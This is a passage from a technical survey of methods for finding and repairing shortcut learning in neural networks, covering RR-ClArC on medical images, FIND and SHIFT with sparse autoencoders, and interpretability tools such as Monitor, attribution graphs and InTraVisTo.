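### Artefacts that cover the whole image

A mask is no use if the artefact is a change in brightness or colour, because it would cover the lesion as well. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, therefore applied the penalty to activations instead of pixels. Their method, RR-ClArC, adds this term to the loss:

(∇ₐf(a) · v)².

Here f(a) is the output that the rest of the network computes from the activations a, and the gradient ∇ₐf(a) measures how the output responds to a small change in each activation. The gradient's product with v measures how the output responds to slightly more or less of the artefact, and training pushes this response towards zero. The developer can limit the penalty to one class, so that a network can learn to ignore a timestamp when identifying a fish but still use similar features to recognize a digital clock.

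The method needs the right direction, and the weights of a linear classifier often point the wrong way. Suppose one neuron responds to plasters and to bright lighting, and a second responds only to lighting. A classifier detects plasters best by subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's, so its weights are (1, −1). But adding a plaster changes only the first neuron, so the true direction is (1, 0). Projecting out (1, −1) would leave half of the plaster's signal in the first neuron and put the other half into the second.

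Dreyer and colleagues instead calculated the direction from how each neuron's activation varies with the presence of the artefact. In VGG-16, the cosine similarity between this direction and the average change the artefact caused was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.6 for directions from linear classifiers. *Reveal to Revise* used a linear classifier, which may partly explain why projection achieved so little there.

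With the better direction, the penalty worked well against brightness. Dreyer and colleagues brightened some hand X-rays from one age band and trained VGG-16 on the data. Its accuracy was 78.8% on clean images and 49.8% on brightened ones. RR-ClArC raised accuracy on brightened images to 77.7% without changing accuracy on clean ones. Other repairs reduced accuracy on clean images. For EfficientNet-B0 and an almost invisible pattern hidden in the skin photographs, RR-ClArC raised accuracy on contaminated images from 62.9% to 75.6% but lowered it from 84.2% to 78.7% on clean ones. Projection reduced the same network's clean accuracy to 19.7%.

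### Correcting only when necessary

Bareeva and colleagues investigated why projection does so much damage and found that photographs of pale skin or white patches scored high on the direction for light reflections even when they contained no reflection. Projection therefore removed information about the skin along with the reflection.

They proposed correcting an image only under a set condition, which can be that a detector finds the artefact, that the network predicts a class linked to the artefact, or that both are true. They corrected for plasters, pen marks and reflections together and tested the networks on skin photographs without any of these. Correcting every image by projection lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 83.3% to 61.0% and that of EfficientNet-B0 from 85.3% to 51.5%. EfficientNet-B0's F1 score fell to 8.5, which suggests that it classified almost every lesion as an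 ordinary mole, the most common class. Correcting only the images that met both conditions gave an accuracy of 83.0% for ResNet-18 and 84.4% for EfficientNet-B0.

The disadvantage is that the correction may not switch on when it is needed. On photographs that all carried a pasted reflection, VGG-16 scored 20.1% without correction, 56.8% with projection on every image, and 27.4% when both conditions restricted the projection. A hospital where most photographs contain the artefact might prefer to correct every image, unless doing so makes the network useless on the rest.

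### Four medical datasets

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce the work of labelling which images contain an artefact. The user starts with a few affected images and computes an artefact direction from them. The program scores every other image by its value along that direction, vᵀa. The user then inspects the highest-scoring images, corrects their labels and repeats the process. Some of the highest-scoring images were photographs with rulers or X-rays with pacemakers that earlier annotators had missed.

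The choice of layer matters. In the tenth convolutional layer of VGG16, a randomly chosen X-ray with a pacemaker scored higher than one without in 98% of comparisons, but in the fourth layer it did so in only 70%.

The experiments used skin photographs, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (ECGs). Pahde and colleagues added artefacts to one class in each dataset. For example, they added a black circle like a microscope's edge to 20% of the melanoma photographs and brightened 10% of the X-rays showing an enlarged heart. The table gives accuracy on clean images, then on contaminated ones.

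| Network and artefact | No correction | RR-ClArC | Projection of every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, black circle | 85% / 25% | 82% / 64% | 42% / 58% |
| ResNet50, black circle | 87% / 28% | 86% / 76% | 82% / 59% |
| Vision transformer, black circle | 81% / 27% | 81% / 31% | 81% / 30% |
| VGG16, brightness | 83% / 53% | 83% / 82% | 77% / 78% |
| ResNet50, brightness | 81% / 44% | 82% / 79% | 72% / 76% |
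| Vision transformer, brightness | 80% / 25% | 80% / 31% | 80% / 32% |

For the two convolutional networks, RR-ClArC repaired most of the damage and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most three points. It barely helped the vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Only RRR made much difference for the transformer, although the abstract reports successful mitigation in all three designs. RRR raised the transformer's accuracy on photographs with the circle from 27% to 59%, but lowered it on clean ones by four points. It also used exact masks, which the researchers had only because they had inserted the circle themselves.

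The program's masks worked as well as exact ones for the circle in VGG16, where both gave up to 73% on contaminated images. In ResNet50, the program's masks gave 43% or 44%, compared with 51% for exact masks. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) also reports mixed results. Reweighting image regions at test time helped significantly with photographs of celebrities but only modestly with chest X-rays, possibly because fluid around the lungs doesn't always appear in the same place.

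The ECG experiment shows that accuracy can miss a serious error even on contaminated data. Pahde and colleagues added a second of constant signal to half the training records from patients with a thickened heart wall. When they added it to all the test records, accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%, presumably because the score covers 23 conditions. But the network wrongly diagnosed a thickened heart wall in 43% of patients who didn't have one. Projection reduced this to 2% and RR-ClArC to 9%, with no loss of accuracy on clean records.

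### Recognizing the artefact

All these corrections depend on a person recognizing the artefact. An unusual cluster may contain a rare but medically sound reason for a diagnosis, and the program can't distinguish this from an artefact. Pahde and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that developers and medical experts judge the clusters together, but their experiments don't include a study of doctors doing so.

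A shortcut may not look unusual if the network uses it often. In the ECG data, half of the records in the affected class contained the artefact, and they formed a large, ordinary-looking group. The 2025 paper therefore divides each class into its typical prediction strategies and inspects all of them, including the common ones. One strategy covered half of the test records and relied on the constant signal.

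Some artefacts are also hard to see. When Pahde and colleagues displayed example images for the neurons that responded to brightness, the images didn't clearly show what the neurons had in common, although clustering the X-rays did separate the brightened ones. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists other sources of shortcuts, such as particular scanners, hospital routines and the mix of patients. Even an experienced radiologist might see nothing wrong in a cluster of X-rays from one scanner.

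Most of the artefacts in these experiments were already well known or planted by the researchers, so the results provide little evidence about whether people would notice an unfamiliar one. The blue borders around the aeroplanes are better evidence, since SpRAy exposed them after manual inspection had missed them.

### Cues with medical meaning

A dermatologist may draw on the skin beside a lesion because the lesion looks suspicious. The pen mark then carries information about the doctor's opinion. Pahde and colleagues still count it as an artefact because, although it has a medical meaning, it has no causal effect on the diagnosis.

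Whether to remove such a cue depends on what the model is for. A system that screens photographs before any doctor has seen them can't rely on pen marks, and a network trained to look for these marks may miss unmarked melanomas. A system that helps a specialist give a second opinion could reasonably use everything in the picture, though it might then just repeat the first doctor's judgement. Scores on contaminated images can't settle this choice, because anyone who judges a model by them has already assumed that the cue is worthless.

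Chest drains raise the same problem. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain in an X-ray makes that diagnosis more likely, but the patients who most need a diagnosis don't have a drain yet. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes a classifier that overestimated the probability of a collapsed lung in images with a drain and underestimated it in images without one. The paper proposes adjusting the predicted probabilities separately for the two groups, without changing the network's internal features. Developers can do this even if they can't retrain the large pretrained network that extracts those features, but they still have to know that drains matter and which images contain them.

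### One shortcut after another

A network that loses one shortcut may depend more on another. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models, reports that Li and colleagues demonstrated this effect. Bareeva and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' work to warn that retraining can strengthen shortcuts that nobody has labelled.

In a 2023 experiment, Pahde and colleagues corrected VGG-16 for pen marks, then plasters, then rulers. They kept the earlier penalties in place so that the network wouldn't relearn the cues they had already corrected, and after each round they measured its reliance on all three artefacts.

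| Corrected so far | Relevance on pen marks | Relevance on plasters | Relevance on rulers | Accuracy, original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 18.4% | 45.5% | 24.2% | 80.1% |
| pen marks | 13.1% | 35.0% | 21.3% | 80.0% |
| pen marks, plasters | 12.8% | 16.8% | 16.8% | 79.7% |
| all three | 14.6% | 15.7% | 8.5% | 79.9% |

Correcting for pen marks also made the network rely less on plasters, perhaps because some of its features respond to both. The only increase in reliance was for pen marks in the last round, from 12.8% to 14.6%. Over the three rounds, accuracy on contaminated images rose by 0.6 to 3.1 points, depending on the artefact, and accuracy on the original images fell by 0.2 points.

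Pahde and colleagues found no new shortcuts. However, they had retrained only the last layers, which can reuse existing features but can't create new ones in earlier layers. They note that new shortcuts might appear if a stronger bias required retraining more of the network. They also relied on SpRAy and CRP to search for new shortcuts, and SpRAy had already failed to find the letter "L" in the hand X-rays.

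## Switching off features that people judge irrelevant: FIND and SHIFT

In Reveal to Revise, a person who recognizes an artefact still has to collect examples of it before the program can correct the network. FIND and SHIFT, two methods for text classifiers, skip this step. A person looks at the network's learned features one at a time and decides whether each is relevant to the task, and the program switches off those that aren't.

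*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) introduced the older of the two methods, Feature Investigation and Disabling, in which people judge parts of the model. In most earlier systems, people judged single predictions, as when Ribeiro and colleagues had crowd workers mark irrelevant words in newsgroup posts. Such feedback can correct only the errors that appear in the chosen examples, and many local corrections can together make the model worse.

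### A word cloud for each feature

FIND treats a classifier as two parts. The first turns a text into a list of numbers f = (f₁, …, f_d), called features. The second is a single layer that multiplies the features by weights W, adds constants b and converts the resulting scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The weights show which class each feature supports, so anyone who knew what each feature detected could interpret this layer directly.

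The experiments use small convolutional networks with 30 features. Each feature's value is the highest score that its filter gives to any run of two, three or four words in the text. For each feature, the program collects the highest-scoring phrase from every training text and draws these phrases as a word cloud, with larger type for higher scores. One cloud contains "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

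Ten crowd workers look at each cloud and choose the class it suggests, or say that it could be either. The program compares the majority's answer with the class that the weights favour and disables the feature if the two differ. The "love" feature would be faulty in a sentiment classifier that counted it as negative. It would also be faulty in a classifier that sorts products into categories, because people love all kinds of products.

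To disable features, the program changes the last layer to

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b),

where p holds the class probabilities, Q is a mask of the same shape as W, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Every entry of Q starts at 1. Setting column i to 0 cuts feature i off from every class. The program then fine-tunes W and b on the original training data and leaves the mask and the first part of the network as they are. Fine-tuning can't bring the feature back, because the mask multiplies its weights by zero whatever they become.

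### Can people judge a feature from its word cloud?

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested this on networks trained on very little data, because such networks were likely to learn both useful and accidental features. They trained three restaurant-review classifiers on 500 examples and three product classifiers on 100. Crowd workers rated the word clouds, and the researchers used the ratings to divide each network's features into the best, middle and worst ten. They measured performance with macro F1, which gives every class equal weight.

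| Features disabled | Restaurant reviews | Product categories |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| best ten | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| worst ten | 0.743 | 0.821 |

Removing highly rated features hurt performance more than removing low-rated ones in both tasks, so the workers could tell good features from bad ones. The evidence that removing the bad ones improves a network is weaker. The gain on restaurant reviews was 0.011, while the scores of the three networks had a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the product classifiers got slightly worse.

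The method also depends on word clouds that accurately show what the features do. For a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, the researchers built the clouds from the words with the highest and lowest LRP scores. On restaurant reviews, disabling the ten best-rated features lowered the network's score by only 0.001, less than disabling the middle ten or the worst ten. The researchers concluded that these clouds might not show what the features did.

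### Biased data

The second experiment was about gender bias. One group of networks learned to tell surgeons from nurses by their biographies, and another learned to recognize abusive messages from a dataset in which texts about women were often labelled abusive. The researchers measured bias by comparing error rates for texts that mention men and texts that mention women:

FPED = |FPR − FPR_men| + |FPR − FPR_women|.

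For the biographies, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of surgeons whom the network classifies as nurses. If that happened to 4% of all surgeons, but to 1% of the men and 15% of the women, FPED would be 0.03 + 0.11 = 0.14. FNED is the same sum for the false negative rate, the share of nurses whom the network classifies as surgeons.

| Task and judge | FPED | FNED | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
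| Biographies, no repair | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Biographies, crowd workers | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Biographies, one annotator | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive messages, no repair | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abusive messages, crowd workers | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Abusive messages, one annotator | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

For the biographies, the crowd workers disabled about 11 of the 30 features, which roughly halved the bias. But they kept features that responded to phrases such as "she supervises nursing students", which include words for both gender and occupation. The researchers then had one annotator disable every feature whose main phrases included a gendered word. This removed 12 features and reduced the bias further, with almost no extra loss of accuracy.

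On abusive messages, the crowd's repair made the bias worse. The workers had again kept mixed features, such as one that responded to "these girls are terrible". Fine-tuning may have made the last layer put more weight on these features after 12 others were disabled. The single annotator, who followed the stricter rule, disabled 18 features and reduced the bias slightly, but macro F1 fell by 0.04. The researchers introduced that rule after seeing the crowd's results and reported both repairs on the same test data, so the annotator's figures are not a fully independent check.

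### Data from somewhere else

The third experiment tested whether a classifier would still work on texts from another source. Networks trained on newsgroup posts classified texts as being about Christianity or atheism. Many of their features for atheism responded to the names of people who posted often, such as Keith and Schneider. After the crowd disabled about 14 of the 30 features, macro F1 rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on religious and atheist web pages but fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts, so a team that tested only on newsgroup posts would have rejected the repair.

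Disabling features helped less when the training data had no such obvious shortcut. In networks trained on clothing reviews, the crowd disabled six features, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which often occur in positive reviews. Macro F1 fell from 0.862 to 0.856 on clothing reviews and rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music reviews.

The experiments on bias and on new sources lack a comparison with disabling the same number of features at random. The first experiment suggests that the choice of features matters, but it does not show how much that choice contributed to the gains in these later experiments.

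Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues name two obstacles to using FIND on larger networks. First, the basic version of BERT has 768 features before its last layer, so people would have to judge a lot of word clouds. Second, when a feature detects both useful and harmful patterns, neither keeping it nor disabling it is a good choice, as happened with the mixed features in both bias tests. They suggest combining FIND with methods that separate a network's features more cleanly.

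### Sparse autoencoders

One such method is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a combination of simpler features. Suppose that in some layer a female pronoun adds 2 to each of two neurons, while a hospital word adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. A text with both gives the activations (3, 1), and neither neuron alone is enough to tell what is present. Rewriting the activations as 2 · (1, 1) + 1 · (1, −1) separates the amount of "female pronoun" (2) from the amount of "hospital" (1).

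The autoencoder has to discover these directions without labels. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the activations x as

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x).

Each vᵢ is a direction of length 1, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i in this input, b is a constant and ε(x) is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. If x̂ stands for the right-hand side without ε(x), training minimizes

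‖x̂ − x‖ + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …).

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes every active feature, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each input with only a few features. λ sets the balance between the two terms, and Marks and colleagues used 0.1. A sparse autoencoder produces a very long code that is mostly zeros, unlike the variational autoencoder in the iNNspector example, which compressed an image into a short code.

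They trained autoencoders for every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, on about 2 billion tokens of text. Each autoencoder had 64 features for every number in the activations it rewrote, and left between 1% and 15% of the variation in those activations unexplained. They then recruited machine-learning researchers online to rate how easy features and neurons were to interpret, from 0 to 100. Among those that mattered most in a task about biographies, features averaged 81.5 and neurons 36.0.

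### The steps of SHIFT

SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming, uses these features to repair a classifier built on a language model.

1. The program finds the features that most affect the classifier's output on its training data.
2. A person inspects each of them and decides whether it is relevant to the task.
3. The program sets the irrelevant ones to zero whenever the classifier runs.
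4. If necessary, the developer trains the classifier further on the same data, with those features still off.

The first step is an ablation test on a large scale. Let m be the classifier's error on an example, −log of the probability it gives to the correct label. The effect of feature i is m with fᵢ set to zero, minus m as it was, so a positive effect means that the classifier does worse without the feature. Running the model again for each of many thousands of features would take too long, so the program estimates the effect from the gradient:

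effect of feature i ≈ −fᵢ · ∂m/∂fᵢ.

To make the estimate more accurate, the method combines gradients taken at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero. Marks and colleagues call the features with the largest effects, together with the connections between them, a circuit. Attribution graphs later extended this idea to larger language models.

For the second step, the person sees the texts in which a feature is most active and the words that become more or less likely when it is switched off. One feature responded to female words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so the researchers switched it off. They kept another, which responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

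### Professors and nurses

In the biography experiment, the training data contain only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts the label perfectly. A method that looks for, or gives more weight to, training examples where this shortcut fails would find none. The test data contain equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M. The classifier's circuit had 67 features, and they judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. The table shows how often each classifier's answer matched the person's profession and how often it matched the answer one would guess from the person's gender. A perfect classifier would score 100% on the first and 50% on the second.

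The two scores also give the accuracy in each half of the test data. If P is the accuracy on profession and G the match with gender, accuracy is P + G − 50 for male professors and female nurses, and P − G + 50 for female professors and male nurses.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy, gender as in training | Accuracy, gender reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
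| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 93.4% | 73.2% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with test labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen with test labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 92.8% | 84.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

The original classifier misclassified three quarters of the female professors and male nurses. SHIFT with retraining matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although it never used a biography of a female professor or a male nurse. Testing only on new biographies like those in the training data would have been misleading, as with the cows and camels, because the original classifier scores higher on them than any other classifier in the table.

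Accuracy in the worst of the four groups remained below the average. It rose from 24.4% to 76.0% with SHIFT and to 89.0% after retraining, compared with 91.9% for training on balanced data.

For two of the comparisons, the researchers used gender labels from the balanced data, which SHIFT did not use, to pick the 55 neurons or features that contributed most to predicting gender. Ablating the neurons still worked much less well than SHIFT. The researchers had planned to run SHIFT on neurons too, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Ablating features chosen by people worked as well as ablating features chosen using labels, and better in the worst group, where the choice based on labels reached only 62.9%.

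The concept bottleneck is a fairer comparison for SHIFT because it needs no gender labels, only 20 keywords about the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure". It measures how close each biography's activations are to those of each keyword and trains a classifier on these 20 numbers alone. It closed about 69% of the gap between the original classifier and the one trained on balanced data, while SHIFT closed 86% without retraining.

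### When understanding is the repair

After learning something about a network from CNNVis or explAIner, users had to work out what to do about it, usually in a separate program. In SHIFT, when a person notes that a feature detects female words, that note explains part of the network, identifies a fault in it, and serves as the instruction to switch the feature off.

Unlike a user of ActiVis, she doesn't have to suspect the shortcut beforehand. SHIFT shows her 67 features selected for their effect on the output, including the gendered ones. The biography experiment only partly tests this advantage, because Marks and colleagues judged the features themselves and had built the dataset around gender. A stricter test would give the features to people who knew the task but not the planted shortcut.

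The drawback is that people's mistakes also change the model. The crowd workers who kept "these girls are terrible" read the phrase correctly but still left the network more biased. The procedure can't catch such a mistake unless the developer has test data in which the shortcut and the label disagree. SHIFT can repair a classifier without such data, but Marks and colleagues needed the balanced biographies to confirm that it had worked.

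In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This was a small step towards systems such as Silico, in which agents inspect and change a model. They gave Claude the five texts that activated a feature most and the five words it promoted, and Claude scored the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. The researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the instructions until agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, reached 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, which is moderate for concepts that are easy to define. Claude often gave a score of 0 to features that were related to a concept.

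### Ablating concepts during training

FIND and SHIFT both start from a classifier that has already learned a shortcut. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) instead introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which switches off chosen concepts while a language model is being fine-tuned.

The last steps of FIND and SHIFT show on a small scale why this can help. A weight's gradient is proportional to its input, so the weights applied to a feature held at zero get no gradient. Training then has to reduce the network's error in some other way, ideally by teaching it the intended task. In the biography experiment, retraining with the features off raised accuracy from 88.5% to 93.1%, even though gender still predicted every label in the training data.

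Fine-tuning a whole language model is a harder case. SHIFT retrained only a linear classifier on top of fixed activations, so the classifier could use only the information already in them. A model whose layers are changing could learn to represent the unwanted concept in a new direction that the ablation doesn't cover. Developers would therefore need to test the finished model without the ablation, on held-out data where the unwanted concept and the intended task lead to different answers. They also have to choose which concepts to ablate before they know which shortcut the model will learn.

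### Where simpler methods do better

All these uses of sparse autoencoders depend on the autoencoders finding good features. Several results from 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on whether they do, though these results concern different uses.

In the best-known negative result, from 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to recognize harmful requests from a language model's activations. They trained detectors on some methods of disguising a request and tested them on others. A linear classifier, or probe, separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even on the new disguises. Detectors that used a single sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. Detectors that used about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new disguises. The team had hoped that a few meaningful features would generalize better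 than the probe. They decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being.

This result doesn't apply to SHIFT, because the faulty biography classifier was itself a linear probe. A probe works well when the labels match the intended concept, but the labels on the biographies matched gender equally well, and the probe learned gender.

The same project supports using autoencoders to find shortcuts. One of the features that best separated the team's harmless examples from its harmful ones detected question marks, because the harmless set contained questions while every harmful request was an instruction. The team removed such differences before training, so the linear probe also benefited from what the autoencoder had revealed.

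Simpler methods may find the same shortcuts, however. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports similar success at finding misleading cues without autoencoders. As Smith and colleagues describe it, one can train a linear probe and read the general web text that activates it most strongly. A probe that had learned to detect question marks, for example, would respond most strongly to questions. This finding matters more for SHIFT than the one about detection, because it concerns the step in which a person discovers the shortcut. But the method doesn't supply separate features to switch off once the shortcut is found.

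A feature that looks meaningful may not be one the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) built artificial data with known features, on which autoencoders reconstructed 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the true features. On real activations, versions with partly random directions or activation patterns were as easy to interpret as fully trained ones. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that a feature matters. SHIFT partly protects against this problem because it selects features by their effect on the output, and the balanced biographies show whether removing them helped. However, it cannot remove features that the autoencoder misses, so a shortcut in the unexplained part ε(x) would remain after the repair.

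Changing features can also cause side effects that a test of one classifier won't show. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* describes amplifying the features that make a language model refuse unsafe requests. The model resisted manipulation better, but its performance fell on several general benchmarks, even with safe inputs. Marks and colleagues had no comparable damage to measure because the biography classifier has only one task, but someone who ablated 55 features in a chatbot would have to check for it.

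Researchers have also turned SHIFT into a benchmark for autoencoders, and its reliability is a separate matter. Karvonen and colleagues score an autoencoder by

S = (A_ablated − A_original) / (A_balanced − A_original),

the share of the gap in accuracy that ablation closes. In the faster version that became standard, the program selects features with a probe trained to predict gender, so it already knows the shortcut that SHIFT was designed to discover. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that when the program ablated 500 features, the score fell as an autoencoder received more training, which would imply that training makes autoencoders worse. With 10 features, it fell for two of the four autoencoders he trained. He recommends that researchers stop using the score to evaluate autoencoders. His finding undermines rankings of autoencoders, but not the improvement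 that Marks and colleagues measured directly in their classifier.

That improvement still comes from one small model and one pair of professions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* counts it among the few cases in which autoencoders had helped with a practical task, but notes that each of these studies examined a single example, with comparisons of varying rigour. The biography experiment lacks an obvious comparison: once the features had revealed that the classifier relied on gender, a developer could have deleted the pronouns and first names from the training biographies and trained an ordinary classifier on the result. If that worked as well, the autoencoder would have been needed only to expose the shortcut.

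## Tracing and editing a language model by hand

SHIFT repaired a small classifier with a single task. Chatbots do many tasks, and a fault may first appear as one odd answer. Several interactive tools let a person start from such an answer, inspect the computation that produced it, change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

These tools work on transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each one. Every layer adds something to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write a token's hidden state after layer l as

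h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾.

The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term m comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of neurons that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

### A model that ranks 9.11 above 9.8

In 2024, language models often claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Transluce, which also built Docent, investigated this error in Llama 3.1 8B with Monitor, an interface it released that year. Steinhardt's *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* lists it among several puzzling behaviours that his team used Monitor to understand.

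Monitor depends on a catalogue that Transluce prepared in advance, in which a language model briefly described what activates each of Llama's 458,752 MLP neurons. These descriptions averaged 0.61 on an automatic measure of quality, compared with 0.55 for descriptions that people wrote for a sample of neurons. When a user asks Llama a question, Monitor selects the neurons that stand out and groups those with similar descriptions, so the user sees a few topics instead of thousands of neurons.

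For the question about 9.8 and 9.11, one group of neurons related to the September 11 attacks and another to Bible verses. Both are consistent with Llama's mistake of calling 9.11 larger, since 9/11 comes after 9/8 in a calendar and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 in a book of the Bible. Transluce set neurons in these groups to zero, and Llama then answered that 9.8 was larger.

This ablation is better evidence than the neurons' labels, but the question has only two likely answers, so almost any disturbance could change the answer of a model that is close to undecided. A convincing check needs many pairs of numbers. If Llama was ordering decimals like verses, switching off the neurons should help it compare 7.9 and 7.12 but make no difference for 7.2 and 7.9, which come in the same order either way. Switching off an equal number of other active neurons should help much less.

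A reader's comment under *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' letter, reports a similar experience. The reader asked Llama how many r's are in "berry", and Llama answered zero. Monitor showed groups of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader turned those neurons off, Llama correctly answered two. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that someone outside the team could follow the same steps.

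Neither change would make a good permanent repair, because a chatbot needs its Bible neurons when someone asks about the Bible, whereas SHIFT's biography classifier never needed its gendered features.

### From a list of neurons to a graph

Monitor's groups of neurons don't show what activated those neurons or which later neurons they influenced. Attribution graphs are meant to show these connections. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced software for making them and a public interface on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. A user types a prompt, and the program builds a graph in four steps.

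1. It runs the prompt through transcoders, small networks trained beforehand to imitate the model's MLPs. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses only a few features at a time, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input.
2. It makes a node for each token, each active feature and each likely next token. Further nodes stand for the part of every MLP's output that the transcoders fail to predict.
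3. It calculates how much each node contributed to each later one.
4. It removes the nodes and connections that contributed little to the answer, since the full graph would be far too large to read.

The third step is possible because the program holds the attention pattern fixed at the values it had for this prompt. The input to a feature t is then a simple sum over earlier nodes s,

zₜ = Σ aₛwₛₜ + constant,

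where aₛ is the activation of node s and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t. The connection drawn in the graph is the product aₛwₛₜ. If a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 4 from features about Texas, 3 from features about capitals and −1 from everything else, its input is 6, and the user can see where most of it came from.

In the best-known use of the method, Anthropic's researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model might have memorized the whole answer, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. A path from "Dallas" through features about Texas to "Austin" would suggest the second. A user can test this by replacing the Texas features with features about California. If the hypothesis is right, the model should then name California's capital. When the researchers tried this, the model answered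 "Sacramento".

This is a much more specific test than switching off the Bible neurons. Damage alone could stop a model from producing "Austin", but it would be unlikely to make the model produce "Sacramento". Because the user makes the change in the original model, the test can also reveal when a graph describes only the transcoders' imitation of that model.

Each graph covers one prompt and only part of the computation, and Anthropic describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. Because a graph holds attention fixed, it can show that information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended to the first. If much of the influence passes through the nodes for unexplained output, the user can't tell what that influence consists of.

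The first public version of the circuit tracer worked with small open models such as Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Users can label and share their graphs and change feature values to test an idea. Neuronpedia (2026) still offered the tracer, along with a separate steering tool.

### Writing a digit into a hidden state

InTraVisTo lets a user edit a hidden state without training an additional network. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025) present it as a tool for people who can't program. It displays a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer, and each cell shows the token that the hidden state at that point most resembles. The program finds this token by comparing the hidden state with the model's own token vectors, relying mainly on the input vectors in the lower layers and the output vectors in the upper layers.

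In an example from Brunello and colleagues, Mistral 7B had to write the number 13843234 backwards. It produced 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping the sixth and seventh digits. For the first wrong digit, the model's prediction settled about one layer later than for the correct digits, and with a lower probability. The MLP in the fourth-last layer had contributed an 8, the correct digit, but the hidden state still decoded to 3. The researchers suspected that the model had computed the right digit around layer 29 but failed to pass it on.

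They then wrote an 8 into the hidden state. If e₃ and e₈ are the vectors for the two digits, scaled to length 1, the new state is

h′ = h + (h · e₃)(e₈ − e₃).

The product h · e₃ measures how much "3" the state contains. If the product is 5, the formula subtracts 5 units of "3" and adds 5 units of "8".

The model now produced 432348313. The two digits were in the right order, but an extra 3 had appeared at the end, where the model had previously started a new line. A figure caption in the paper omits this 3, though the text discusses it. At that position, the lower layers still predicted a new line, and the prediction changed to 3 at the layer where the vector was injected. Brunello and colleagues suggest that the model would never have produced this vector at that layer itself, and that the vector disturbed later tokens through attention. They could have checked this by typing the correct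 beginning, 432348, into the prompt and letting the model continue. If the extra 3 had appeared again, the injected vector wouldn't have been the cause.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the suspected cause, because writing an 8 into the state would probably produce an 8 whatever had gone wrong before. The other evidence for a weak contribution at layer 29 is that the tool attributed 1.7% of the information flow to that MLP and at least 1.8% to other components of the layer, which is a very small difference.

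### Explaining the analysis to non-specialists

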